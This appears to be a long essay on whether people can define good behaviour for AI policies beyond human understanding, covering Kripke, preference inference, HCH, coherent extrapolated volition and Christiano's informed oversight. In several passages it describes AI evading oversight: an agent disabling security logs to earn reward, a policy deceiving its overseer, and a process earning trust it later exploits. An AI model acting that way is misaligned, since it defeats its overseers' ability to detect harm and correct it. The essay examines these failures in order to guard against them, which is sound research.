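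The most natural reply is that you meant plus because you would have given the sum if asked. The claim that we "would be happier with" one policy than another relies on the same kind of fact, so Kripke's objections to the reply apply to it as well. People can't have a disposition to respond to a number or policy too large for them to take in. They also make systematic errors. If people's responses determine what they mean, someone who always forgets to carry a digit has made no mistake and is just following a different rule. Likewise, a policy that reliably fooled everyone into being happy with it would be good by definition. Facts about what we would say also don't seem to settle what we ought to say.

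Kripke objected to the qualification "if we had larger brains" because nobody knows what people with such brains would do, and they might go insane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports a sharper objection from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. A woman with a brain the size of the universe might add any two numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean that the same woman with an ordinary brain has it in her to become world champion. Theories that define the good by what idealised advisers would want have to meet this objection.

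Even so, Kripke's argument gives no special reason to doubt that good behaviour has a meaning in H. It applies equally to addition, and we don't conclude that a sum too long for any human has no right answer. It also applies in L, where the sceptic about good behaviour accepts our standard.

David Lewis's reply addresses the strangest alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought quus was a less natural meaning than plus because its definition switches partway from one instruction to another. A standard that reverses at the edge of L is even less natural, because the edge moves whenever someone extends the time limit. Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to mathematical functions, but it seems good enough to rule out a reversal that nobody has reason to expect.

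Naturalness doesn't help us choose between happiness alone and happiness plus beauty, since both are natural things to care about. People agree on a method for addition, such as working column by column, and they accept the result when a machine follows it further than they can, but they haven't agreed on such a method for goodness.

Crispin Wright's reply to Kripke may even help the sceptic. Wright holds that what a person intends depends on their own best judgment about what they intend. If our standard of good behaviour works in the same way, it could stop applying where we have no best judgment.

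### Can behaviour reveal what we want?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't learn people's preferences from their behaviour alone, even if we look beyond their verdicts and have a complete record of what they would do in every situation. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever a machine does to help the person, its choice is therefore at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the record.

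Scientists usually deal with problems like this by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. Another is that they want nothing and act as they do regardless. A third is that they hate everything they do and get every decision wrong.

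A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. If we put a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner in any believable explanation, we get another that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well, but in which the person wants the opposite. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether it is helping someone or harming them.

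Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's claim that a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without a further assumption. They call the assumptions needed here normative. People must share many of them, since we constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and our judgments often agree.

This counts against the idea that our preferences can be read directly from our behaviour. Asking people for verdicts doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because we still have to assume that someone who says "A is better" is expressing a preference for A. In L that assumption is harmless, and people could say so if it led to silly results. In H it has to hold for people talking about things they don't understand, and nobody can tell if it fails.

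### When the concepts change

The standards discussed so far use terms that apply to policies both within and beyond human reach. But a very capable policy may describe the world in terms that ours don't fit. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all. The goal may then be undefined until someone translates it into the new model's terms.

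To see how a translation could work, de Blanc considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer program searches for the best match between the two models, so that each predicts the effects of moving, and what the agent will see, about as well as the other. The program matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the goal carries over as one would hope. But it matches the middle place of the new corridor about equally with the second and third places of the old one.

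If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, this translation would give full value to the second place in the new corridor and about half value to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that is correct, because the old model had no middle place and so the original goal doesn't settle how much it is worth.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing to use on large models. He also notes that people go through the same kind of change and that we should find out how they cope. Often they cope well. People wanted warm houses before physicists knew what heat was, and they went on wanting them afterwards. Goals seem to survive when they concern something that both models pick out, like the end of the corridor or a warm room. A goal that depends on a distinction the new model doesn't make, or makes in a different place, can be left without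 an answer.

### No fact, an unknown fact or an unstated one

Someone who says we have no standard for a policy in H could mean that there is no fact about whether it behaves well, that there is a fact but we can't know it, or that there is a fact but we can't yet put it into words. Suppose a policy in H runs a city's water supply and adds a compound that nobody understands.

The compound might cause cancer in forty years. Everybody knows that this would be bad, but nobody can find out in time whether it will happen. The vulnerability that the evaluator missed and the value of f for a string of 11 bits are similar. In all three cases our standard applies, and we lack only information.

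Alternatively, the compound might subtly change how people pay attention to one another. Nobody has a word for the change, but people would object if somebody described it well. Here they lack a concept, and the features they judge by don't include the one that matters. It seems reasonable to say that the change was bad before anyone could explain why, because people would recognise the explanation as describing something they already cared about.

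Or the compound might let the members of a household share their memories so completely that it is unclear whether the house contains four people or one. The question of whether each resident agreed to this may have no answer. We developed the idea of consent among people with separate memories, and it may not cover this household, just as the goal of standing in the second place does not cover the middle of the longer corridor. In that case people would have to decide what counts as consent rather than discover it.

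In principle, we can tell these cases apart by asking what would settle each one. More evidence would settle the question about cancer, and a better description would settle the one about attention. If people had all the evidence, understood every description and still disagreed without anyone having made a mistake, we would have good reason to think there was no fact of the matter. But we can't put people in that position for a policy in H, so the three cases may look alike to us.

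To be right, the sceptic needs it to be true of every policy in H that there is no fact about whether it is good, and none of the arguments here establishes that. Kripke's argument would also remove the facts about policies in L. Neth's example and the proof about behaviour show that our evidence doesn't determine what we value, but there may still be a fact about what we value. The corridor example makes it plausible that only some questions have no answer, since the goal of standing at the right-hand end was preserved.

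Either mistake could do serious harm. If people wrongly decide that there is no fact, they will see no reason to object to the compound, and the city will go on drinking a poison. If they wrongly assume that there is a fact, they may let the policy answer the question about consent because they think it knows more than they do, and mistake the policy's own choice for a discovery.

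## Could the verdict of idealised human deliberation settle what is good there?

What people would conclude if they had all the evidence about a policy in H could define good behaviour there, provided that question has a definite answer. This could work even if nobody can give them the evidence and nobody ever works out the answer. The limit Ω is Christiano's most exact version of this idea, because it consists entirely of things that a real person would do in a day.

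### Amplification with only the human left

Let h stand for everything a certain person would do in a day, whatever they observed, using any tools except the policy A. An amplification procedure F is then a simple program that calls on h and A, so A⁺ = F(h, A). Starting from ∅ and amplifying repeatedly gives

∅⁺ = F(h, ∅)

∅⁺⁺ = F(h, F(h, ∅))

∅⁺⁺⁺ = F(h, F(h, F(h, ∅)))

and so on. Since ∅ does nothing, the person is the only working part, however many rounds there are. The program is easy to write down but extremely slow to run. With ten questions for each person, the sixth round already takes 111,111 days of human work.

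If the answers stop changing as the rounds go on, the resulting policy is Ω. Amplifying Ω changes nothing, so Ω = F(h, Ω). Christiano says the sequence converges under some simple assumptions about ergodicity, but he doesn't state them. Roughly, a process is ergodic if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

A person might pass every question on to a copy and repeat whatever comes back. Starting from ∅, this person never answers anything, but any answer would satisfy Ω = F(h, Ω), because a person whose copy said "yes" would say "yes" too. If the person instead answers unaided one time in a hundred, the chain of copies ends after about a hundred steps, and the equation has one solution, which is no better than asking one person.

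The other awkward person asks a copy and says the opposite. If the person says "yes" when working alone, the answer alternates between yes and no from round to round and never settles. If they contradict the copy only nine times in ten and agree with it otherwise, the chance of a "yes" goes from 100 per cent to 10, 82, 24 and 70, and eventually converges to 50, where both answers are equally likely.

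So a little randomness can make the answers settle without making them good. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique describes a similar case, in which a neural network's Go moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to produce the first one's later states directly only reaches the same final answer sooner.

Most people are more sensible than these two, and on many questions their views probably do stop changing as they reflect. But we have least reason to expect this for questions about policies in H, which nobody has experience of answering.

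### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016, some months before he described Ω, Christiano defined HCH by imagining a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

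If the amplification procedure lets people exchange only plain questions and answers, Ω is HCH. Ought describes a version called strong HCH, in which Hugh can also send follow-up questions and include pointers to other agents in his messages. Each reply comes with a pointer to the agent's new state, and the old state remains available, so Hugh can go back to a colleague as she was before a conversation and ask her something else. Each amplification procedure has a different limit Ω.

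No real system can reach these limits. A reader's comment on *Humans consulting HCH* describes a version for a machine that learns by prediction. The machine first learns to predict the human's output, then its own earlier predictions, and so on. Reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds of training.

### What Ω would do and what Ω would approve

Defining good behaviour as doing what Ω would do fails for policies in H, in much the same way that mimicry failed for the robot stacking blocks. Suppose Ω forecasts a harvest of 50 tonnes, a policy C in H forecasts 60, and the harvest is 60. C's forecast is better, but under this definition it is a fault because it differs from Ω's. If amplification preserves the ranking, Ω never does as well as a policy in H, so a policy in H would have to get worse to act like Ω.

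Alternatively, a policy behaves well if Ω would approve of what it does. People can judge some things they couldn't produce, so Ω might prefer C's behaviour to its own. We could learn about H only from this definition, but it requires Ω to understand what it is judging. To judge the compound that a policy adds to a city's water, Ω would have to know whether the compound causes cancer in forty years. It would also need a concept for the change in how people pay attention to one another, and a view on whether that change matters.

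If the policy learned all this from patterns that no team can restate, Ω has two choices. It can approve whatever looks good, in which case a policy that deceives Ω successfully is good by definition. Or it can reject whatever it can't follow, in which case the definition condemns harmless and harmful policies alike. (Christiano later tried to say how much an overseer must know, under the name ascription universality.)

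### One person with time to reflect

Christiano had already tried to define a goal by what a person would approve. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains, the approach specifies an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts this as a formula:

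U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI system then takes the action with the highest expected value of U.

According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the 2012 construction starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment where the imagined person reflects with the help of a computer. The outcome of that reflection supplies U. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously have terrible consequences.

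The AI system doesn't have to run the reflection, because it can reason about the likely result, just as we can know that the product of two even numbers is even without multiplying them. One reader worried that the system might still use up the universe's resources trying to find the exact answer. Another asked whether it might steer the imagined person towards a definition that is easy to satisfy. A third replied that the person should receive no messages from the system.

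*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the hard part to simulated people. Its alternative is to find out how humans actually decide, idealise that procedure by its own criteria, and give the result to the AI system. The objection is a good one if we hoped to learn how to work out what people value, but weaker if we only want a definition, because a definition can refer to work that nobody has done. Any mistake the imagined person makes would then become part of the definition, though.

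### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In an ordinary sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposes extending the idea to everyone and to the whole future, so that an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

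Yudkowsky describes three ways the extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" means it could come out in many different ways. "Muddle" means the extrapolated person would contradict themselves, for instance by refusing a banana if they had one and complaining if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At the greatest distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

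Many verdicts about H are likely to be distant in this sense. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. It should be easier to justify forbidding something on the basis of a distant volition than to justify requiring it. Two days after writing the essay, he was less sure that such rules belonged in the starting design, because they could make it too hard to replace that design with a better one.

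Christiano's construction is precise because it fixes one person and one environment, but that choice doesn't explain why everyone else should accept the verdict. Yudkowsky's proposal includes everyone and acts where their extrapolated wishes agree. The process can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that, and it stops or calls a programmer if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. But he describes his measures as ad hoc, and the step that turns a brain into a volition as "something complicated". Without knowing what that step is, we can't say what the verdict on any policy in H would be.

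### An adviser who knows everything

Moral philosophers discussed such definitions before anyone applied them to machines. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself, so the definition uses what he wants for the real Lonnie rather than what he wants for himself.

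Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), calls the general view idealising subjectivism. On this view, something has value for you if, and because, you would have the right attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" means that the adviser's verdict makes the thing valuable and isn't just evidence that it is. We can't check that verdict against the facts, as we can when an ordinary expert and a novice disagree, because the verdict is supposed to be the standard.

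Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light about in complicated patterns. He says that it's a bit like happiness, that it probably isn't conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe warns would be a ridiculous mistake to choose. Yudkowsky's preference for prohibitions doesn't settle the choice, because with only two worlds available, galaxy Joe's prohibition on choosing the puppies is also a demand to choose the mirrors.

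Boghossian objected that what a woman with a brain the size of the universe would say tells us little about the woman we know. Ω seems less vulnerable to this objection, because the people in it have ordinary brains and an ordinary day, so every step is one that a real person would take. Their joint conclusion may still be as strange as anything galaxy Joe wants, but we could at least trace it back to such steps.

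### Two orders of reflection

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that a single adviser may not be able to have full information. To compare lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but no one person can know certain combinations of lives in this way. For example, somebody who has seen everything can't also know what it is like to have seen very little.

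Suppose the adviser must judge the compound that lets the members of a household share their memories. She spends a year in such a household and a year living alone. Her approval of sharing starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she approves of the compound if her score ends above 0.5. The year in the household moves her score halfway from its current value to 1, because she grows used to company. The year alone moves it halfway to 0, because she comes to prize her privacy.

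| Order | After the first year | After the second year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, then alone | 0.75 | 0.375 | Against |
| Alone, then household | 0.25 | 0.625 | In favour |

Both orders are reasonable, and both give her the same experiences. However many times she repeats either order, her approval ends up near ⅓ after a year alone and near ⅔ after a year in the household. The average of the two is 0.5, which doesn't give a verdict either way.

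Railton's definition tells us to ask the fully informed adviser, but two different advisers fit that description. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Each year then starts from 0.5, so she remembers one year that took her to 0.75 and another that took her to 0.25. Full information still doesn't determine how much weight she should give each memory. Strong HCH has the same problem, since Hugh could return to the adviser as she was before either year and send two copies of her down different paths.

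Ω would still give a verdict, because the person at the top asks about one life before the other, and that order determines the result. But Carlsmith points out that people's choices about how to reflect may depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or which books they read first. If the top person's breakfast decides the order, it also decides whether the compound is good. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the split would count as spread, and the system should leave the options open. This seems the better response to a question that may have no answer, though it means there is no standard for that policy until people choose one.

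### Who picks the procedure?

Ruling out one of the orders as a distortion would require some way to tell a good argument from a hack. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* needs the same distinction, because it defines what is right by what we would decide after considering more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards the same person thinks it opened their eyes.

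He considers three ways to choose a procedure of idealisation, and finds problems with all of them:

- We could choose it without reference to what the person wants. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't tell anybody how to settle a conflict between two things they value.
- We could use the procedure that the person favours now. People often have no settled view about this, and they can be wrong about it. Some would choose to fix their beliefs early and never learn the truth.
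- We could use the procedure that the idealised person would favour. This is circular, and far too many procedures pass the test. A woman who has just left the household may well say that the household should come last.

It is also unclear when the deliberation should stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten spending a thousand years checking every step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Defining Ω as the limit removes the need to pick a number, provided the limit exists. But somebody must still choose whose day it is, how the copies talk to one another, and what tools they have.

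Carlsmith also gives the best reply to his own worries. Perhaps many procedures agree in the end, and a little vagueness is harmless, since there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Few of his possible idealised selves would devote the universe to producing helium. Similarly, almost any adviser who knew that the compound causes cancer would reject it, whatever they had lived through first. So idealised deliberation can set a standard for the policies in H on which reasonable procedures agree, if the advisers have the relevant facts.

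### A day may be too short

Christiano accepts that people may need more than a day to find out what they value. They might have to reflect for a long time or study how their own brains work. If so, Ω could be wrong about their values however many people it contains. The adviser's two years show why notes don't always help. A worker can read that living alone for a year made someone prize her privacy, but reading this won't change the worker in the same way.

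Starting afresh each day does keep people in Ω from drifting very far from where they began, though. They don't have time, for example, to be converted by a novel that takes a week to change its readers' minds. The person in the 2012 proposal has as long as they need, so they can learn things that can't be learned in a day, but they may also turn into someone whose judgment we would no longer trust. Lengthening the day gives people more room to learn and to drift, and without a standard we can't tell learning from drift. Christiano's main reply is that a policy can do well enough with a few simple facts about what people want, above all that nothing terrible should happen. This reply gives up on a full definition of what is good.

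### Can the deliberators go wrong together?

The good intentions of the people in Ω may not carry over to the whole system, as with the man in the Chinese Room. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique describes a group that sets up an evolutionary search for whatever its members will approve. If the search becomes much cleverer than they are, he expects it to find ways of manipulating them.

The size of Ω makes this worse. If people go badly wrong on one day in a million, as Christiano imagined of himself, six rounds in which each person asks ten questions have about a one in ten chance of including at least one such day. Nine rounds would include about 111 on average. Most would do little harm, because a bad answer deep in the tree matters only if the people above believe it, but a lapse that produces a persuasive argument could do more.

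In a real system we could call the result a failure by comparing it with what people wanted, but if what people want means what Ω approves, there is nothing to compare it with. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by having the extrapolation look ahead for anything people would later regret and change the rules in advance. This works only if the later regret is free of manipulation.

He was more hopeful about longer lives, and told Christiano that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, although it might go wrong in the ways civilisations do. Such a civilisation is close to the person imagined in 2012, with unlimited time and some company, and much less like workers who each spend a day on a single question.

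### Small steps towards a better judge

In a reply to Carlsmith, Christiano agreed that "good" can't simply mean what an idealised version of oneself would judge good. He still thought the idea was a useful rule of thumb for people who are too busy preventing a catastrophe, or fighting one another, to work out what is good. They could imagine versions of themselves without these problems, and trust those versions to decide how to idealise further. He hoped that idealising in small steps, each endorsed at the step before, would avoid merely self-approving procedures.

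He also warned that even the simplest step involves a value judgment. More time to think may change who has power in a group, or which of one person's conflicting desires prevail. After dealing with the most urgent problems, people will have to decide which kinds of idealisation are best, and then face the original questions about what is good.

This brings back the problem of reachability. A chain of judges in which each endorses the next has the same form as a chain of amplifications, and it can stop short in the same way. There may be judges who understand policies in H perfectly well but whom no earlier judge in the chain would have reason to trust.

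## Could an overseer who knows everything the policy knows judge it?

Christiano's chain of judges selects each new judge by whether the previous one would endorse it. We could also select a judge by what it knows. If an overseer knew everything that a policy in H knows, the policy would have no hidden knowledge to exploit, even if the overseer could never have built the policy. Christiano calls the problem of finding such an overseer informed oversight. In *Towards formalizing universality* he tries to define the property the overseer would need, which he calls ascription universality.

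### An attack that looks like protection

Suppose you train an agent to defend your computer system. You can't always tell whether an attack has succeeded, so you reward the agent when you see no sign of an attack. Training then favours any action that makes you think all is well, whether that is keeping intruders out or disabling the logs that would have recorded them.

Seeing everything the agent sees doesn't solve this. You could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not realise that a few of them switch off an alarm. To discourage the agent from causing trouble, you have to detect any trouble it causes deliberately, so a small gap in your understanding can be as bad as not watching at all.

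A cleverer overseer may not be enough either. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one for how good it judges the weaker one's output to be. If this judgment is "efficient" relative to the weaker agent, meaning roughly that the weaker agent can't predict where it is wrong, the weaker agent does best by honestly trying to produce good output. But the overseer can be much cleverer overall and still lack one fact the agent has, like the judge who doesn't know which picture the machine copied. If the overseer gives 10 points to the plan that disables the logs, and the agent can tell that the plan is worth −50, the agent gains from a mistake the overseer can't see.

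One reader asked Christiano why the overseer shouldn't just give low marks to actions it doesn't understand. He replied that we understand only some of the many consequences of any real action, so actions don't divide neatly into those we understand and those we don't. Some actions also work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who forbids them will lose to competitors who don't. The overseer could accept such actions because similar ones have worked before, but those may only have appeared to work. Asking the agent to explain itself helps only up to a point. The agent may leave out the reason its action is bad, and some of what it has learned may be complicated regularities in its training data that no short explanation conveys.

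### What does a computation believe?

To say that an overseer knows everything a policy knows, we need a way to tell what each believes. Christiano finds out what the overseer, A, believes by asking it. If we ask A whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that answer counts as its belief. This method would fail with someone who spoke only Spanish or who lied, but we choose the overseer, so we can require one that answers honestly in a language fixed in advance.

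We can't require this of the policy. It may be a network that answers no questions, or one that answers them dishonestly. Christiano therefore considers an arbitrary computation, C, and allows many ways of attributing beliefs to it:

- We can assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out what it would have to believe for its actions to make sense. From a chess program's moves, we might infer that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is the time one move takes).
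- We can look at how C's output depends on the facts. If C returns 1 for the number 113,327, but would have returned 0 if that number had not been prime, then in a sense C knows that it is prime.
- We can look at C only under certain conditions, or at only part of it. If a system answers differently in Spanish and in English, we can attribute two sets of beliefs to it.

Christiano doesn't say which of these gives C's real beliefs. He wants A to do at least as well as any set of beliefs that a "reasonable" method would attribute to C. A method is unreasonable if it produces the beliefs itself. Anyone could attribute an accurate weather forecast to a rock, for instance, but only by making the forecast themselves. He doesn't define "reasonable" exactly and considers this the most informal part of the proposal.

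### Trusting one set of beliefs over another

We can't define "A is better informed than C" to mean that A's beliefs are more accurate on every question. Nobody can meet this standard, because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. Suppose a die has landed on 2, and someone tells you only that the number is even. Your probability that it landed on 6 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is further from the truth.

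Christiano instead asks whom a particular judge would trust. Let E stand for the judge's beliefs, so that E[X] is the value the judge expects some quantity X to have. Let E¹ be the overseer's beliefs and E² the beliefs we attribute to the policy. Then E¹ dominates E², from the judge's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The vertical bar means "given", and Φ(E¹, E²) is a piece of information about what the overseer and the policy believe. The left side is what the judge expects X to be after learning that information. The right side is what the judge then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, the judge adopts the overseer's view whatever else they learn about either set of beliefs.

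For example, let X be 1 if there is an intruder in the computer system and 0 if there isn't, so the expected value of X is the probability of an intruder. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer's estimate is 0.7 and the policy's is 0.2. The right side of the equation is then 0.7, so a judge who satisfies the condition also puts the probability at 0.7. The policy's estimate makes no difference because the judge trusts the overseer to have already taken into account whatever led the policy to it.

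Now suppose the overseer lacks the policy's evidence. All three started at 50–50, and the overseer and the policy then examined separate clues. The overseer's 0.7 is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3 in favour of an intruder, and the policy's 0.2 to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 7 to 12, or a probability of about 0.37. The judge should therefore expect 0.37 rather than the overseer's 0.7, so this overseer doesn't dominate the policy.

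The condition is demanding because Φ can include the policy's beliefs. If the test gave the judge only the overseer's answers, an overseer who answered 0.5 to every such question would pass as long as the judge had no better guess. But that overseer would fail once the judge learned that the policy's estimate was 0.2 and had any reason to take it seriously.

A "nice" property is, roughly, one that is simple to define and that we could report by giving approximate answers to a limited number of questions. The answers are approximate because exact ones can lead to paradox. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A judge who learns that the estimate is exactly 0.49 knows that X is 1, and no longer agrees with the overseer. A judge who learns only that the estimate is about 0.5 can't tell whether it is below 0.5, and may well expect 0.5 too.

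How the overseer arrived at its beliefs also matters. Two programs might give the same estimate, one through a long calculation and the other because somebody typed the number in. The judge could reasonably trust the calculation and ignore the typed number, even if it happened to be correct.

### An overseer that grows with the policy

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because there is always a computation more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore writes the overseer as A[C], where C is the computation it oversees and its resources depend on C. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

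He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. One of his targets is for an idealised version of HCH with a budget of kn to dominate the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k. If k were 3, a computation with a budget of a million would need an overseer with a budget of three million. If k grew with C, oversight would take too much computation for the policies that need it most. A constant multiple is practical if training rarely uses the overseer. For instance, an overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the policy should evaluate fewer than one in ten of its actions.

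In the idealised version of the proposal, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. A debate of n rounds between perfect players might dominate any fast computation that uses n − 1 rounds of claim and reply. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C trains a neural network, the debaters might share the network's weights and internal activity throughout training.

This hint could extend our standard of good behaviour into H. Amplified people who start from their own judgment may never find the pattern that the crop-price network finds in past harvests. An overseer with access to the network and its data only has to understand the pattern, because the network has already found it. An informed overseer might therefore be able to judge a policy that amplification can't reach.

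Nobody has shown that such an overseer exists. Christiano considered debate and several forms of HCH, and thought none of them was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

### Four kinds of reasoning an overseer would have to match

Christiano tests the idea on computations that seem hard to dominate. In three of his four cases, the computation C searches for a program f that correctly predicts the answers to old questions, then uses f to answer new ones. We have reason to trust f because its earlier predictions were correct, so an overseer can't ignore what f implies.

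The easiest case is a program, f, that makes deductions. It might start from the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, then work out whether he is bluffing. An overseer who can see the old data can check how well the axioms explain them. Suppose f has called 20 bluffs correctly in a row. The chance of this is about 12 per cent if the axioms are right and f succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but about one in a million if f is guessing. Even an overseer who first gave the axioms one chance in a thousand should now be over 99 per cent sure of them. The overseer can then reach f's conclusions by following the same deductions.

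In the next case, f predicts by simulating physics. Suppose it simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation arguably contains a lot of information about what they are doing, but only as the positions of atoms. The overseer can confirm the physics from the data as before, but it also needs a "bridging hypothesis" that relates atoms to people. It might search for one that accounts for other things it knows about the room. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the search that found the physics, since physics that explains facts about people must already contain part of the connection.

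The third case is a method of reasoning unlike any that people use. f fills in a matrix, a large table of numbers in which each row and column stands for a statement. Each entry is supposed to give the probability that two statements are both true. The entries must satisfy certain constraints. For example, if rain and a strike together would mean that a match is cancelled, the probability of rain and a strike can't exceed the probability of rain and a cancellation. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, f picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and takes its forecast from the entry in one corner.

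A small invented example shows why this might work. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.5, the chance that the stock market rises is 0.6, and f has to fill in *a*, the chance of both:

| | Known truth | Rain | Market rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known truth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | *a* |
| Market rises | 0.6 | *a* | 0.6 |

The determinant is 0.06 − (*a* − 0.3)², which is largest when *a* is 0.3. That is 0.5 times 0.6, the right answer if rain and the market are independent. So f treats these two statements as independent because no constraint connects them.

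But a program that emerged from a search would not have labelled rows. The overseer would see a table of numbers and one good stock market forecast, while an unlabelled row might hold the probability that a dam is about to burst. To match the knowledge in the table, the overseer has to work out what each row stands for and whether to believe it.

The argument about determinants might not help. An argument for why f works could be much harder to find than f, and far longer. Christiano also expects that some good methods have no clean argument for them. Without one, the overseer would have to rely on f's record. It could suppose that f forecasts well and that its constraints match the proposed labels by coincidence, or that the labels are right and the real world tends to fit tables with large determinants. The second explanation accounts for both the constraints and the forecasts. Christiano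 hopes that a careful reasoner would find it simpler exactly when we would accept it on reflection, but he calls this discussion speculative and has no formal theory of the reasoning involved.

In the last case, C contains a process f that designs a new method of reasoning, g, and starts using it with little or no testing, so there may be no record of success from which to judge g. We trust g only because we trust f and f expects g to work. An overseer who already knows what f knows will understand why f expects this, and can use that knowledge when examining g. Christiano is "tentatively optimistic" about this case. He is much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", such as the matrix, because success on old questions gives the overseer reason to trust the forecasts but doesn't reveal what else the computation has worked out.

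Christiano compared trusting such a process to trusting the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without proof. If Ramanujan's intuitions are right whenever we can check them, we can reasonably trust the results we can't check. A reader worried that a process that is right wherever we can check might be almost as likely to be wrong elsewhere as right, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano didn't see why this should be so likely, and he thought it would be catastrophic only if the process had its own goal and was telling the truth to earn trust that it would later exploit. An overseer who knew everything the process knew would know about that plan. This is a good reason to want such an overseer, but it doesn't tell us how to get one.

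### From shared knowledge to sound rewards

If we had an ascription universal overseer, there would be a short argument that its rewards encourage good behaviour. Let U(a) be how good an action *a* really is:

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate, E¹[U(a)].
2. The agent chooses the action with the higher reward, say a₁ over a₂.
3. So the overseer expects a₁ to be better than a₂.
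4. By dominance, a judge who learns this also expects a₁ to be better, even after hearing what the agent believes.

In the computer example, an overseer who knew less than the agent might give 9 points for repairing a weakness and 10 for disabling the logs. An overseer who knew what the agent knew would give −50 for disabling the logs, so the agent would repair the weakness.

The argument concerns what we should expect, and it doesn't guarantee a good result. A policy can still trick its overseer by luck, if it relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano claims that the policy's scheming would no longer be evidence that something bad will happen. If the policy designs a computer with a backdoor that would work, the overseer knows about the backdoor too. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when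 they have a reason to expect harm, and the argument would remove that reason.

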